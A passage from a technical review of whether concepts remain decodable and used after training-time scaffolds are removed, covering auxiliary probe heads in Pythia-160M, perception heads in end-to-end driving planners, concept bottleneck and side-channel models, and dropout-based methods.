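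| Designated words | Weight w | Head loss | Rise in prediction loss (nats) | Fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (twin) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | plain | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 1.0 | plain | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | 0.1 | balanced | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 1.0 | balanced | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The gain was even larger for the word eight positions back, which fresh probes identified with 99% accuracy in a model with 64 designated words and 12% accuracy in the twin.

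For 64 words with the balanced loss, the increase in next-token loss is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.015 to +0.034 nats over three pairs of runs). For 512 words, the model gives the correct next token 13% to 18% less probability. Dingeto points out that the 512 targets have to fit into a hidden state of 768 numbers. However, the 512-word runs also used ten times the head weight, so the table doesn't show how much of the larger increase comes from the number of words.

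The choice of head and layer mattered less. A nonlinear head on the sixth layer also gave an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, although the prediction loss rose by 0.09 nats. A linear head on the ninth layer raised the AUC from 0.77–0.79 to 0.95–0.98, and the prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats.

The effect did not spread to words that no head covered. In the story models, covering only some of the facts reduced accuracy in reading the others from 21–27% to 10–15%, but this did not happen in Pythia-160M. A hospital that trains a head for bone spurs should therefore not expect calcification to become readable as well.

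Training with heads made Pythia's hidden states easier to decode, both for linear probes and for a language model that Dingeto trained to describe those states in words. When Pythia had trained with heads, 44% of the recent words this model named had occurred, compared with 6% for the twin. But a probe that found the same share of the words that had occurred was right about 80% of the time, so the descriptions conveyed only part of what the hidden state held.

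This is strong evidence that heads can make chosen content readable in one small model. Dingeto tested no model larger than 160 million parameters and ran most settings only once. The figures also describe the model immediately after the heads are removed, and further training can quickly erode the gain.

### The head that always answered "absent"

The 512-word head that made nothing decodable had trained with the plain loss, which rewards a constant answer of "absent" when words are rare.

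Suppose a word occurs in 2% of the text windows. A head that always gives it a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If the head learns to always predict 2% instead, the loss falls to 0.10, even though its output doesn't depend on the hidden state. Such a head also barely trains the layers below it. For a linear head with weights v, the gradient that reaches the hidden state is (p − y)·v, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. A head with constant output has weights near zero, so this gradient is also near zero.

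Dingeto's balanced loss multiplies the penalty on present words by the inverse of their frequency, up to a factor of 100. The factor is 50 for the word that is present 2% of the time. Always predicting 0.02 for that word now gives an average loss of 3.93, while always predicting 0.5 gives 1.37. No other constant does noticeably better, so the head must use the hidden state to reduce the loss much further. With this change, probes could read all 512 words.

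The shortcut can also appear with fewer words. When Dingeto lowered the head weight from 1.0 to 0.3 with 64 words and the plain loss, the AUC for word presence fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.79–0.81, about the same as the twin's. The head for the word eight positions back stayed 100% accurate at that weight. It has to choose one word from many, so a constant answer helps little. Developers who want a yes-or-no head for a rare concept should therefore check it with a fresh probe before removing the head, while they can still change the loss and continue training.

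### Readable content that hardly affects behaviour

Dingeto found that patching the supervised layer changed behaviour only slightly, by about 0.003. Dingeto concludes that RECAP certifies what an activation stores but not what the model uses.

We would expect that from the gradients, and it fits Laguna and colleagues' comparison, where a concept head made concepts easier to read but hardly improved the answers. Still, the figure is weaker evidence than the probe results. It appears in a single sentence of the paper's limitations, with no unit, no random patch for comparison and no matching figure for the twin. Later transformer layers can also attend to the positions where the words occurred, so they don't need a summary of recent words at the current position. A patch at one position might therefore change little even if the model used those words heavily.

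A better test would patch only the probe's direction for one designated word, such as "doctor", taking the replacement value from a text without that word. It would then measure the probability of related words, such as "patient". Comparing the result with the same patch in the twin, at matched strength, and with patches along random directions would show whether the heads had made the model rely more on the probe's direction.

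### Driving planners

Self-driving cars provide a practical example of heads used mainly for training. An end-to-end planner turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. Many planners also train with perception heads, which detect vehicles, map lanes or predict how other road users will move. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls such auxiliary tasks one of the main reasons that modern systems work. According to the survey, tasks used only in training can improve a planner's representations without making the deployed system more complex, and they are justified if they improve the final plan. That standard is sensible for engineers, but meeting it doesn't show whether the planner uses the concepts its perception heads were trained on.

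Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, designed a planner whose perception heads can be switched off while the car is driving. All the heads read one shared grid of activations that represents the surroundings from above. The planning head doesn't use the other heads' outputs, so switching them off doesn't change the planned path. With only the shared layers and the planning head running, the system is 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, an earlier planner whose modules feed into each other.

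Before settling on this design, the researchers trained versions without one of the tasks. They compared each planned path with the path a human driver took in the nuScenes dataset.

| Training | Collisions | Path error | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Without mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Without occupancy (where other road users will be) | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
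| Without motion prediction | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Comparing these versions shows that the heads improved the plan through the shared layers. Leaving out the mapping head more than doubled the share of plans that left the road or lane, while collisions and path error fell slightly. This suggests that the planner used lane boundaries, but it could also have used some other feature that the mapping loss improved. Weng and colleagues did not alter the planner's representation of a lane to distinguish between these explanations. The table also gives only one figure per design, with no measure of the variation between training runs.

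Path error is a particularly poor guide to what a planner uses, because a low average error doesn't even show that the planner uses its cameras. In the same study, a simple network that received the car's own motion but no images had an error of 0.557 m, the same as PARA-Drive. But the simple network left its lane about three times as often and, in turns and lane changes, collided in 0.94% of cases, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

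In recent comparisons, perception heads are often dispensable. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained the planner TransFuser with and without perception supervision. It scored 83.6 with supervision and 82.6 without on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a score out of 100. When they also trained its features to resemble those of a large pretrained image model, the scores across five such models were 88.8 to 89.3 with perception supervision and 86.4 to 89.1 without. Another of their planners reached 92.3 without perception supervision. The planner in *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained without perception labels, scored 94.2 on NAVSIM v1.

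One explanation is that pretrained image features already encode vehicles and lanes in a readable form, so the heads add little. Another is that planners can drive well in these tests without representing vehicles and lanes separately. Driving scores are consistent with both explanations. Training new probes on the planners with and without heads would help decide between them, but neither study did this.

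Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, examined the representation. They used perception models as teachers for six planners and discarded the teachers and auxiliary heads before deployment. One method trained planners to give similar features to scenes with similar traffic, routes and future paths. This raised the score of a planner called DrivoR from 46.3 to 47.7 on a hard test set, but lowered the scores of four other planners by 0.14 to 0.94 points. Those four used the same features for planning and for the teacher's loss, so each training update had to reduce two losses at once.

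To check that DrivoR's features had changed as intended, the researchers correlated the similarity between scenes in the planner's features with their similarity in the teacher's. The correlation rose from 0.351 to 0.649 with both of their methods combined. However, they measured the original DrivoR on its raw features and the new version through the small projection layer that had been trained with the teacher's loss. Some of the increase may come from that layer, which the deployed planner no longer has.

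*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates the information available to a planner from the information it uses. The researchers built on PARA-Drive but kept only the object-detection head, because the other tasks had not demonstrably improved driving in initial closed-loop tests, where the simulated car follows its own plan and its actions affect what happens next. They trained the shared layers on perception, then froze them and trained the planner. The planner's attention often fell on distant, hidden or irrelevant places. When they cut off the sides of the grid and merged neighbouring cells before passing them to the planner, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 36% to 57%. Because the shared layers were frozen, the improvement came from how the planner used their output,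 not from better perception. The average path error barely changed, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m.

*Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, a 2023 paper on a planner with four auxiliary perception tasks, examines more directly whether the planning head uses the same information as the auxiliary heads. It compares the weights that each head gives to the channels of a shared feature. Similar weights mean that two heads draw on the same channels. But one channel can hold several kinds of information, so this correlation doesn't show that the heads use the same information.

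Other studies remove modules that feed the planner. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of several modules in a baseline planner made driving only marginally worse, and suggests that the planner had failed to use them effectively. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) removed modules from UniAD in closed-loop simulation. Driving got worse without motion prediction but improved by 17% without the occupancy module. The improvement came largely from faster processing, because the occupancy module could trigger a collision check that took more than 150 milliseconds, often just when an obstacle was ahead. Without the segmentation module, the overall score rose slightly, but 55% of collisions were with static structures, far more than in the other versions. An overall driving score may therefore not show why a module matters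 or what the car loses without it.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to properly testing whether a planner uses its representations of road users. They studied SparseDrive, a trained planner that represents each nearby road user by its own set of activations. They removed one road user at a time, without retraining, and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing relevant road users, meaning those that could physically affect the car, moved the path 9.5 times as much on average as removing irrelevant ones. Yet in some scenes, removing the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as removing a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the standard path measures by less than 0.1 m, so those measures would not have revealed their influence.

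SparseDrive still has these separate representations on the road. In a planner like PARA-Drive, with its heads switched off, a researcher would first have to find the concept in the shared grid, perhaps by training a new probe to find the direction for "pedestrian ahead". The researcher could then replace the grid's values along that direction with those from a matching scene without a pedestrian, and check whether the car now plans to keep its speed instead of braking. If a planner trained with a pedestrian head responds more strongly than an otherwise identical one trained without it, and random directions have little effect, then the head has contributed to the planner's use of the concept as well as to the concept's readability. None of the studies of training-only perception heads described here reports such a test.

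## Models whose concept bottleneck is removed or bypassed

Unlike an auxiliary head, a concept bottleneck is part of the path to the answer, so a developer who removes it has to replace it. The interpretable structure that the deployed model keeps depends on the replacement and on how the developer trained the bottleneck.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a bottleneck model y = f(g(x)), in which g predicts the concepts and f predicts the answer from them. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels and f learns from the true concepts, so when the model is used, f receives predicted concepts that it wasn't trained on. In sequential training, g first learns from the concept labels, and f then learns from g's predictions and can adjust to their errors. In joint training, g and f learn at the same time, so errors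 in the answer also change g.

| Training | Grade error, x-rays | Concept error, x-rays | Birds misclassified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

Independent and sequential training differ only in f, so the choice between them doesn't affect the deployed model if the developer discards f. Joint training does affect it, because the task loss also shapes the layers below the concepts, which may then hold information that the concept labels don't cover. A low λ, the weight of the concept loss, makes this worse. With λ at 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error, so f was already using the scores for something other than their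 stated meaning.

### What can replace the bottleneck

A developer can remove or bypass the concept layer by fitting a new output layer to the layer beneath it, merging the concept layer with the next layer if both are linear, adding a side channel around it, or training an ordinary network to imitate the whole model.

| Change | Decodable | Used | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output on the frozen lower layers | Yes, if the concept scores were accurate | Possibly | Not guaranteed, and unlikely if the concept list is incomplete |
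| Merged linear layers | Yes | As before | As before |
| Added side channel | Yes | Possibly | Only if the output doesn't depend on the channel |
| Imitation by an ordinary network | Possibly | Possibly | The old scores still account for the answers if the imitation is exact |

No published study appears to have removed a trained concept bottleneck and then tested whether the model still represents and uses the concepts. The entries in the table are based on how the networks work and on evidence from related models.

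### Keeping the lower layers

The concepts very likely remain decodable as long as the lower layers stay frozen. The concept layer is usually a single linear layer, so a linear probe with the same weights would reproduce its scores exactly. A well-fitted new probe should therefore do about as well as the old concept layer. On the x-rays, its error would be about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for probes on the standard network.

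Whether the new output layer uses the concepts depends on what other signals it can read. Suppose it reads two signals that always agree, a bone spur signal of size 2 and an unnamed signal of size 1, and either could give the right answer. Fitting usually penalises large weights. The smallest weights that produce the right output of 1 are 0.4 for the spur and 0.2 for the unnamed signal, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. The spur then contributes 0.8 of the output and the unnamed signal 0.2. So a scaffold that makes a concept's signal large can lead a new output layer to rely on it more, but it can't make the layer use a concept that doesn't help.

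The new layer may also pick up information that the bottleneck used to block. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and swapped the backgrounds at test time. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. If a developer refits the output on the original training images, where the background still predicts the species, the bottleneck model could lose some of that advantage. Repeating the background swap after removing the bottleneck would test this with little extra work.

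Merging two linear layers is safer because it leaves the function unchanged. Each concept score's effect on the answer remains, but it is easy to measure incorrectly. Suppose the narrowing score is h₁, the spur score is h₁ + h₂, and the grade is 3 times the narrowing score plus 0.5 times the spur score. The merged layer computes 3.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂. Adding 1 to h₂ raises only the spur score, by 1, and the grade rises by 0.5, which matches the spur score's weight. Adding 0.5 to both h₁ and h₂, which moves along the spur probe's own direction, also raises the spur score by 1, but it raises the narrowing score by 0.5, so the grade rises by 2. Testing one score's effect therefore requires an edit that changes that score and leaves the others alone. Such an edit exists whenever no score is a weighted sum of the others.

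Merging also exposes a weakness in many recent bottlenecks. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two consecutive linear layers can amount to an ordinary linear classifier. If there are at least as many concepts as hidden activations, and the concept layer loses no information, then f's weights can be chosen to reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts mean. Their linear bottlenecks scored over 85% on a 100-class image task when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, and did as well with terms from Roman law.

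The proposed remedy computes the concept scores with two linear layers and a nonlinear step between them. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, to about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. A meaningless list therefore still passes on a great deal of information about the class. The second linear layer can still be merged with the classifier, but the hidden layer beneath them is now trained only to predict the concept scores. This is mildly encouraging for removal, since the dependence on the concept list comes from a layer that a developer can keep.

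### Training an ordinary network to imitate the bottleneck

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If the teacher is a bottleneck model, the student never receives the concept scores, so it can learn about them only from the teacher's outputs.

How much information about the concepts the outputs contain depends on the task. The x-ray model outputs one number, which is not enough to recover ten clinical variables. The bird model outputs 200 species scores, and in the joint version these are a linear function of 112 concept scores. The 112 scores can be calculated from the 200 unless some concepts' weights are linear combinations of others'. The concepts could therefore be decoded from a student that matched the species scores perfectly. But the student might have identified the species some other way, and the concepts might be decodable only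 because they can be calculated from its answer. Likewise, the teacher's concept scores would be enough to predict the student's answers even if the student computed nothing like them.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured which concepts students learn from a teacher, although their teacher was an ordinary image classifier. They used an automatic method to find 20 concepts in the teacher's last hidden layer, then fitted linear probes for those concepts on the students.

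| Training of the student | Variation in the concepts explained, ResNet8×4 | The same, ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 41.5% | 52.7% |
| Matching the teacher's outputs | 54.1% | 66.6% |
| Matching its hidden activations (FitNet) | 41.1% | 53.5% |
| Matching which images it treats as similar (SPKD) | 54.5% | 67.6% |
| Matching the 20 concepts' strengths and relations | 60.1% | 66.7% |

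Output matching alone made the teacher's concepts noticeably easier to decode. FitNet had almost no effect on decodability, even though it improved the students' accuracy. Adding the concepts to the training target helped the first student further, but not the second. These results are encouraging for decodability, but the concepts had no human labels, and Pont and Garth did not test whether the students used them. A researcher could run the same comparison on named concepts by using a bottleneck model as the teacher, and could add the ablations.

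### "There was never a bottleneck"

All of this assumes that the concept layer restricts what information passes through it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that it usually doesn't. The concept loss requires each unit zⱼ to contain enough information to predict its concept cⱼ, but it doesn't limit what else zⱼ contains. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still meet this requirement.

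The argument is correct about the loss, and leakage experiments support it. It applies even more strongly to the layers beneath the concept scores, because they have more capacity and the concept loss constrains them only through those scores.

The remedy adds a third term to the task and concept losses. A small predictor estimates the unit's value from the concept label alone, and the new term penalizes the part of the value it can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the target. Suppose two x-rays with bone spurs have activations of 5 and 2. The concept loss is low for both, so the difference between them can carry other information. The new penalty pulls both towards 3.

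Small differences in a unit's value could still carry information, so the method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit during training. If a unit averages 3.0 for one kind of x-ray and 3.1 for another, the best possible guess of the kind from a single noisy value is right only 52% of the time.

To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some labelled properties out of the concept list and tested how much information the layer contained about them beyond what the concepts provided. The result is a percentage of the initial uncertainty about each property. The first two datasets below contain artificial scenes, and the other three contain photographs.

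| Dataset | Extra information: bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Task accuracy: bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects in a room) | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
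| Animals | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

In the bird data, an ordinary network's layer also revealed 3.8%, so the concept loss had removed nothing measurable there. The strong penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point. On the artificial scenes it removed all the extra information, and task accuracy collapsed because the concepts alone could not give the answer. Almudévar and colleagues count that as honest behaviour, which is right if the goal is sufficiency. The strong penalty was much less effective on photographs, where the CIFAR-10 layer kept nearly all of its extra information.

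With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the measure of how much the layer revealed about the withheld floor and wall colours was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. A model limited to the concepts could identify the shape only about 30% of the time, so the layer was probably still encoding the shape itself, which the measure doesn't count. A low figure for some withheld properties therefore doesn't show that the layer holds only its concepts.

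Corrections were also more reliable in the penalised models. Setting many concepts to their true values sometimes raised the standard bottleneck's error, but the penalised models kept improving as more concepts were corrected. The exception was the animals, where all the designs behaved alike. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar penalty to the concept layer and also reports lower leakage and more predictable corrections.

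Whether the restriction survives in deployment depends on which part the developer removes. In this design, the model computes its output directly from the units, so a developer can delete the parts that predict concepts from units and units from concepts without changing any answer, and the restricted layer stays. If the developer also deletes the restricted layer and refits an output on the wider layer beneath it, the restriction is lost, because the penalty never applied to the wider layer.

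### Adding a side channel

A side channel lets a developer keep the concept layer and still recover lost accuracy. The output then depends on both the concepts c and unnamed information z, which might be a list of activations or a choice among learned rules. The concepts stay decodable because the model still displays them, but how much of the answer comes from z is an open question.

In most such models, correcting a concept leaves z as it was, so z may go on encoding the mistake. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by learning how the two vary together. If an edit moves a concept's score by d, the expected value of a side-channel unit moves by

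d × (covariance of the unit and the concept) / (variance of the concept).

If the spur score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the unit, raising the score from −1 to 2 raises the unit by 1.5. Adjusting the unit along with the score makes an edit more consistent, but part of the edit's effect then passes through unnamed units. The design is reported to be more accurate than competing designs when the concept list is incomplete, with corrections still effective.

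### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure reliance on the side channel directly. They first show that many designs share one form, with a part that predicts c from the input x, a part that predicts z from x, and a part that predicts the answer y from both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over all values of c and z.

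To disable the side channel, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. When z is a list of activations, p(z) can be the average over the training data. The answer then depends on the input only through the concepts. They call this bottleneck mode.

The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the normal prediction and the bottleneck-mode prediction agree. If switching off the side channel changes the answer for 400 of 1,000 x-rays, the score is 60%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error for n independent test cases:

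P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043, so the 95% interval is about 56% to 64%. (The paper prints 58% to 62%, which is a slip. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 cases.)

The score needs a baseline as well as a margin. If a model normally answers "young" for 80% of faces, and answers "young" for every face when the side channel is off, it scores 80% even though the concepts then have no effect on its answers. A useful baseline to report is how often a constant answer would agree with the model's normal answers.

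Debot and Marra tested five model designs on two tasks. In one, the models predicted whether celebrities in 200,000 photographs were male, young or attractive, using concepts such as "blond hair" that don't fully determine the answer. In the other, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves. To limit leakage, Debot and Marra rounded the concept predictions and did not let the task loss change them.

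Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in digit addition with designs that could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. A complete concept list therefore doesn't stop a model from relying on a side channel.

They then added a penalty during training for any difference between the two modes' predictions. Scores rose substantially, and they could choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting the size of the penalty. In one comparison on the celebrity faces, a model with a linear output layer reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" were on unnamed side-channel units when the model was trained without the penalty, but the largest were on concepts such as "gray hair" when it was trained with it. Penalised models also responded better when the researchers corrected their concepts.

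In digit addition, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly for designs whose output part was a neural network. Designs with simpler output parts could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. For example, a linear output can't determine from the digits whether the sum is 9. It would have to score the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 4) above zero and (4, 4) and (5, 5) below zero, but both sets contain the same digits in the same positions, so their total scores are equal. Such a model needs the side channel to combine concepts, even though the concepts are complete. Debot and Marra confirmed this explanation with a rule-based design, which became nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence when they gave it rules from a decision tree.

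The before-and-after comparison slightly favours the penalty. Models trained with it learned a suitable fixed value for the disabled side channel, whereas models trained without it generally received the average value, which their output part may never have received during training. Some of their answers could have changed because this input was unfamiliar. Fitting a fixed value for the unpenalised models too, with their other weights frozen, would separate this effect from the effect of the penalty.

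Debot and Marra also tried a dropout variant, following a method from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). For each batch of training examples, they set the whole side channel to zero with a fixed probability, so the output part sometimes received only the concepts. On the celebrity faces, this raised the independence score only up to the point where accuracy would have started to fall. The explicit penalty raised it further, probably because dropout trains the model to answer well without the side channel but doesn't stop it from answering differently when the channel is on.

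## Models trained with dropout or masks

A developer can also shape a network by switching parts of it off during training, as Debot and Marra did with their side channel. "Feature dropout" can mean dropping random neurons, dropping a whole information path, or masking specific parts of the network so that they learn only from specific data. These scaffolds leave different structures in the weights and need different tests.

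| What training switches off | What the deployed model keeps | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | Redundancy, with several neurons carrying each feature | Erase a probe's direction instead of a single neuron |
| A whole path, such as a side channel | Reliance on the path that was always on | Switch the other path off and count the changed answers |
| Learning in chosen parts, for chosen data | Location, with the knowledge in a known place | Delete that place and measure what the model can no longer do |

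### Random neurons

Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to make each neuron useful without relying on many others. But a useful neuron need not have a single meaning, and dropout favours spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, if training drops each neuron independently half the time and only one neuron represents "bone spur", the next layer loses that feature in half of the training steps. If four neurons represent it, all four are dropped in only one step in 16.

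The copies take up space, so a layer of 16 neurons that keeps four separate copies of each feature has room for only four features. To hold more, neurons have to be shared between features, so that one responds to spurs and calcification and another to spurs and joint narrowing. A person looking at one neuron then can't tell which feature is present, although the next layer can still recover it from the whole group.

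Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, put this argument in mathematical form. They treat a layer as a channel that can carry C bits, and dropout as noise that erases a fraction D of the neurons. A dense code with no redundancy loses that fraction at every dropout layer, so after N layers it retains about

C·(1 − D)^N.

A redundant code can repair the damage from dropout after each layer, so it retains about C·(1 − D) at any depth, where C is the capacity and D is the fraction of neurons dropped. With half the neurons dropped in each of four layers, the redundant code keeps 50% of the capacity and the dense code keeps 6%. This repair is possible in a polysemantic code, where each neuron takes part in several features, but not in a code with one feature per neuron. Marshall and Kirchner also trained an autoencoder, a network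 that encodes its input and then reconstructs it, and found that information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer.

After training with dropout, linear probes may work better than inspecting single neurons. In image autoencoders, higher dropout concentrated the variation in activations along fewer directions, and randomly weighted sums of the activations explained more of the variation in the input. Broad properties of an image may therefore be easier to read from a whole layer, although these experiments did not test named concepts.

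Redundancy also affects ablation. If a network trained with half its neurons missing, its output should barely change when a researcher removes a single neuron, so single-neuron ablation will understate how much the network uses a feature. Erasing a probe's direction is a better test, because it removes all the copies of the feature at once if they rise and fall together.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted how many features a layer holds with and without dropout. They trained small networks on three parity tasks, in which the network must tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. A sparse autoencoder then split each layer's activations into features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation, the number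 of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less.

The feature count fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wide ones were less sensitive. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies use up capacity and displace less essential features. This would explain the effect of width, since wide layers have capacity to spare. However, accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the networks may also have lost features needed for the tasks. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it comes from very small networks on one artificial problem.

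Having fewer features does not make single neurons easier to interpret, since each remaining feature may be spread across more neurons. If the explanation is right, concepts that the task hardly needs would be among the first to disappear from a narrow layer with heavy dropout, unless an auxiliary head's loss preserved them.

### Dropping the side channel

Debot and Marra borrowed their dropout method from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its model, CREAM, splits the features from a frozen image network into two parts. One part predicts the concepts, and the other passes through a side channel that supplies one number per class. The designer draws up a graph that determines which concepts can affect which classes.

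In each training step, CREAM drops the whole side channel with probability p, so the output layer has to learn to use the concepts. (For Srivastava and colleagues, p was the probability of keeping a unit.)

The paper's clothing photographs are a good test because their eight concepts are incomplete. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "clothes" and "tops", so the concepts can't separate them, and a classifier given the true concepts reaches only 60.0% accuracy over the ten classes. CREAM reached 92.4% with a side channel that was dropped 90% of the time during training.

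To see how much the trained model depended on each path, the paper shuffled that path's values among the test images.

| Images | Accuracy | Points lost when the side channel is shuffled | Points lost when the concepts are shuffled | Concept channel importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 92.4% | 35 | 59 | 0.80 |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.4% | 3 | 72 | 0.94 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 72.9% | 1 | 72 | 0.96 |
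| Faces, 7 concepts | 80.9% | 1 | 30 | 0.92 |

With eight concepts, shuffling the side channel left accuracy at about 57%, and a separate CREAM model trained without a side channel scored 57.1%. Shuffling is not quite the same as switching the channel off, because it supplies wrong values instead of none, but the match suggests that the concept path still worked about as well as if it had been trained alone, and that the side channel had supplied almost exactly what the concepts lacked. Consistent with this, the side-channel outputs hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify fully, but varied a great deal for T-shirts and shirts.

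Concept channel importance, the last column, is the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. Suppose the concepts alone lower the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone lowers it by 0.5, and both together lower it by 0.8. The concepts contribute 0.6 if added first and 0.3 if added second, an average of 0.45. Their share is 0.45/0.8, or about 0.56. The paper recommends keeping this share above 0.5, and finds that correcting concepts improves accuracy more when the share is higher.

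This score counts everything that passes through the concept path, including leaked information. On the eight-concept clothing task, an ordinary bottleneck without a side channel reached 91.2% accuracy, 31 points more than the true concepts allow. With a side channel added, such a model could have a high concept share that was mostly leakage. CREAM prevented this by restricting which concepts reach which classes. Removing those restrictions raised accuracy without the side channel from about 57% to 90%.

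Accuracy does not show when a model stops relying on its concepts. One of the paper's experiments on the bird photographs removed groups of concepts and retrained the model. Accuracy stayed nearly the same until more than half the concepts were gone. With p = 0.1, the concepts' share fell below 0.5 after roughly 40% of them were removed, but with p = 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even when only about 10% remained.

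The model can still use the side channel when it is on, despite being trained with dropout. On the incomplete clothing task, the side channel supplied the missing information and the model matched an ordinary network's accuracy, even with a dropout probability p so close to 1 that the channel was almost never on in training.

### Nested dropout

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies dropout to an ordered list of concepts so that any number of concepts from the start of the list is enough for a prediction. The method starts with a frozen network and a sparse autoencoder that supplies a large pool of unnamed patterns. A selection procedure compares the bottleneck with a black-box teacher model and repeatedly adds the pattern that best explains the remaining difference. The order of selection becomes the order of the list.

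Each training step for the final layer draws a random length l between 1 and the number of concepts K, sets every concept after the l-th to zero, and updates the layer on the true labels. Concept i therefore takes part in a fraction (K − i + 1)/K of the training steps. With 100 concepts, the first is always on, the 51st is on half the time, and the last is on in one step out of 100, so the layer can't depend on a late concept to use an early one.

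In use, the model can read the list in order and stop once it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to identify a polar bear with 95%. On three of six image datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the accuracy of the full list. A dataset of skin lesions required 135 concepts to reach 90% of full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%, partly because the classes were difficult and the teacher was weak.

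Nested dropout puts the order only in the final layer, because the network beneath it is frozen. If a developer discarded the list and fitted a new output layer to the underlying network, the order would be lost. A concept can also appear early in the list without being correct, because concepts are selected for how well they help match the teacher. The bottleneck can therefore reproduce a shortcut that the teacher uses, and the patterns are named only after they are selected.

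### Gradient routing

Masks can control what a part of the network learns without switching it off. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give each training example a mask over some of the network's activations. For an activation a and a mask value m, the network computes

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The result always equals a, so the mask doesn't change the network's answer. It does multiply the gradient by m, so when m is 0 the example can't adjust earlier layers through that activation. The masks disappear after training, and only their effect on the weights remains.

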